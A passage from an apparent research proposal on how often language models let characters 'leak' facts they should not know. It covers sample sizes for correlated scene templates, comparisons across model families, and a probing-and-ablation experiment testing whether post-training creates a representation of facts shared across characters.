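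This assumes that every scene provides independent evidence. Scenes often share a template, with only the names or languages changed, and a model that leaks in one version will probably leak in the others. The required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of scenes per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With an invented but plausible correlation of 0.3, the requirements are:

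| Scenes per template | Scenes needed per model | Templates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 356 |
| 3, as in Zhang's 288 language scenes | 570 | 190 |
| 16, as in the false belief passages | 1,958 | 123 |

By this calculation, the 192 passages in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* would provide only about as much information about an overall rate as 35 independent ones. Writing more templates is a better use of time than writing more versions of each. The analysis should also avoid treating related scenes as separate evidence. Zhang does this by repeatedly resampling whole templates to calculate intervals.

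Giving both models the same scenes can reduce the number of scenes needed. If only the post-trained model leaks in 15% of scenes and only the base model leaks in 5%, about 155 independent scenes are enough to detect the 10-point gap. Detecting a 10-point difference in differences takes more, about 710 scenes per cell if the cells are independent, because it combines the uncertainty of four cells. With 720 scenes in two twin versions, four cells per checkpoint and five checkpoints, each model family would produce 28,800 replies before the controls. Zhang's main study used about 41,000 prompts per model, so this is practical for models of around 7 billion parameters.

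Adding scenes can't make up for testing too few families. Like Liu and colleagues, the researchers should calculate the change between stages within each family and then average across families. In six of the seven families in that study, cooperation fell more in the post-trained model than in the base model. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight. Families from the same developer also provide overlapping evidence, and six of the ten that Kou and colleagues studied are Olmo models.

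The researchers should publish the plan for their main analysis before seeing any results. Kou and colleagues registered a plan but chose their main comparison afterwards. Their registered analysis produced a clear effect in only two of the ten families.

### Testing for a shared representation

The internal test would use the invented town, because the researchers control what is true there. They could teach each network 400 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the museum has a clock tower, and teach a second copy of each network the opposite answers. The characters would be Lena, the town archivist, who knows these facts, and Mira, who has never heard of the town.

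The researchers would record the activations just before Lena answers questions about 300 of the facts, and train a probe on them to separate true statements from false ones. They would then test the probe on the other 100 facts, using activations from just before Mira, a baker from the town, a narrator or the Assistant speaks. The right answers are opposite in the two copies, so a probe that relies on wording would classify the statements the same way in both and average 50% accuracy.

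If the probe's accuracy is 90% for Lena and 88% for Mira, the network still separates true from false when the speaker shouldn't be able to. If accuracy falls to 55% for Mira, the information may depend on the speaker, or the probe may have learned something specific to Lena. Training another probe on Mira would help distinguish these explanations. For a matched pair of base and post-trained models, the main result is how much accuracy drops between characters in each model. A large drop in the base model and almost none in the post-trained one would suggest that post-training made the representation more widely shared across characters.

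The next step is to remove the representation:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Here h is the list of activations and u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The formula removes the part of h that lies along u. Lena's accuracy should then fall to chance. The researchers would check whether Mira stops leaking the facts and whether the baker, narrator and Assistant lose them too.

The removal experiment needs several controls. Removing a random direction shouldn't have the same effect. The network should still answer questions about real facts correctly. If it doesn't, the researchers have damaged its general ability to separate true from false. They should also train a new probe after the removal, because the network may represent the facts in more than one direction. If the new probe can still detect the facts, the removal was incomplete.

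Even a clear result wouldn't establish that the network has knowledge of its own, separate from its characters, because characters written by one network could easily share a stored fact. A stricter test would use a story that contradicts what the network learned, such as one in which everybody agrees that the museum has no clock tower. A representation that still marks the tower as real would be a candidate for the network's own view, but only if removing it also changes what the network writes elsewhere.

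### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations could be partly right, so the researchers should compare the pattern of results across conditions rather than try to pick a single explanation. Finding no difference should count against an explanation only if the experiment was precise enough to rule out an effect of, say, 10 points.

| Explanation | Predicted result | Result that would count against it |
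|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the speaker | Base-model leakage approaches zero as signs of Mira's ignorance accumulate | Leakage levels off well above zero |
| Knowing author | Base models already leak substantially, and more in narrated scenes than in transcripts | Base models hardly leak, although permitted use is high |
| Answer-seeking | Leakage rises after training that rewards correct answers, and true remarks leak more than mistaken ones | Leakage doesn't rise at those stages, or mistaken remarks leak just as often |
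| Narrower range of voices | Lines in which a character admits ignorance become less likely after post-training, whoever is speaking | Those lines stay as likely as before, but leakage rises |
| Following instructions | Post-trained models leak less than base models mainly when the prompt states the boundary | The advantage is just as large when the boundary is only implied |
| Better reasoning about perspectives | Boundary answers improve and leakage falls, even when the boundary is only implied | Boundary answers improve but leakage doesn't fall |
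| Prompt format | The gap disappears when both models receive the same format | A similar gap remains in both formats |
| Host-level knower created by post-training | Only post-trained models have a representation that persists across characters and contradictory stories, and removing it affects all of them | Base models have the same representation, or removing it affects only some characters |
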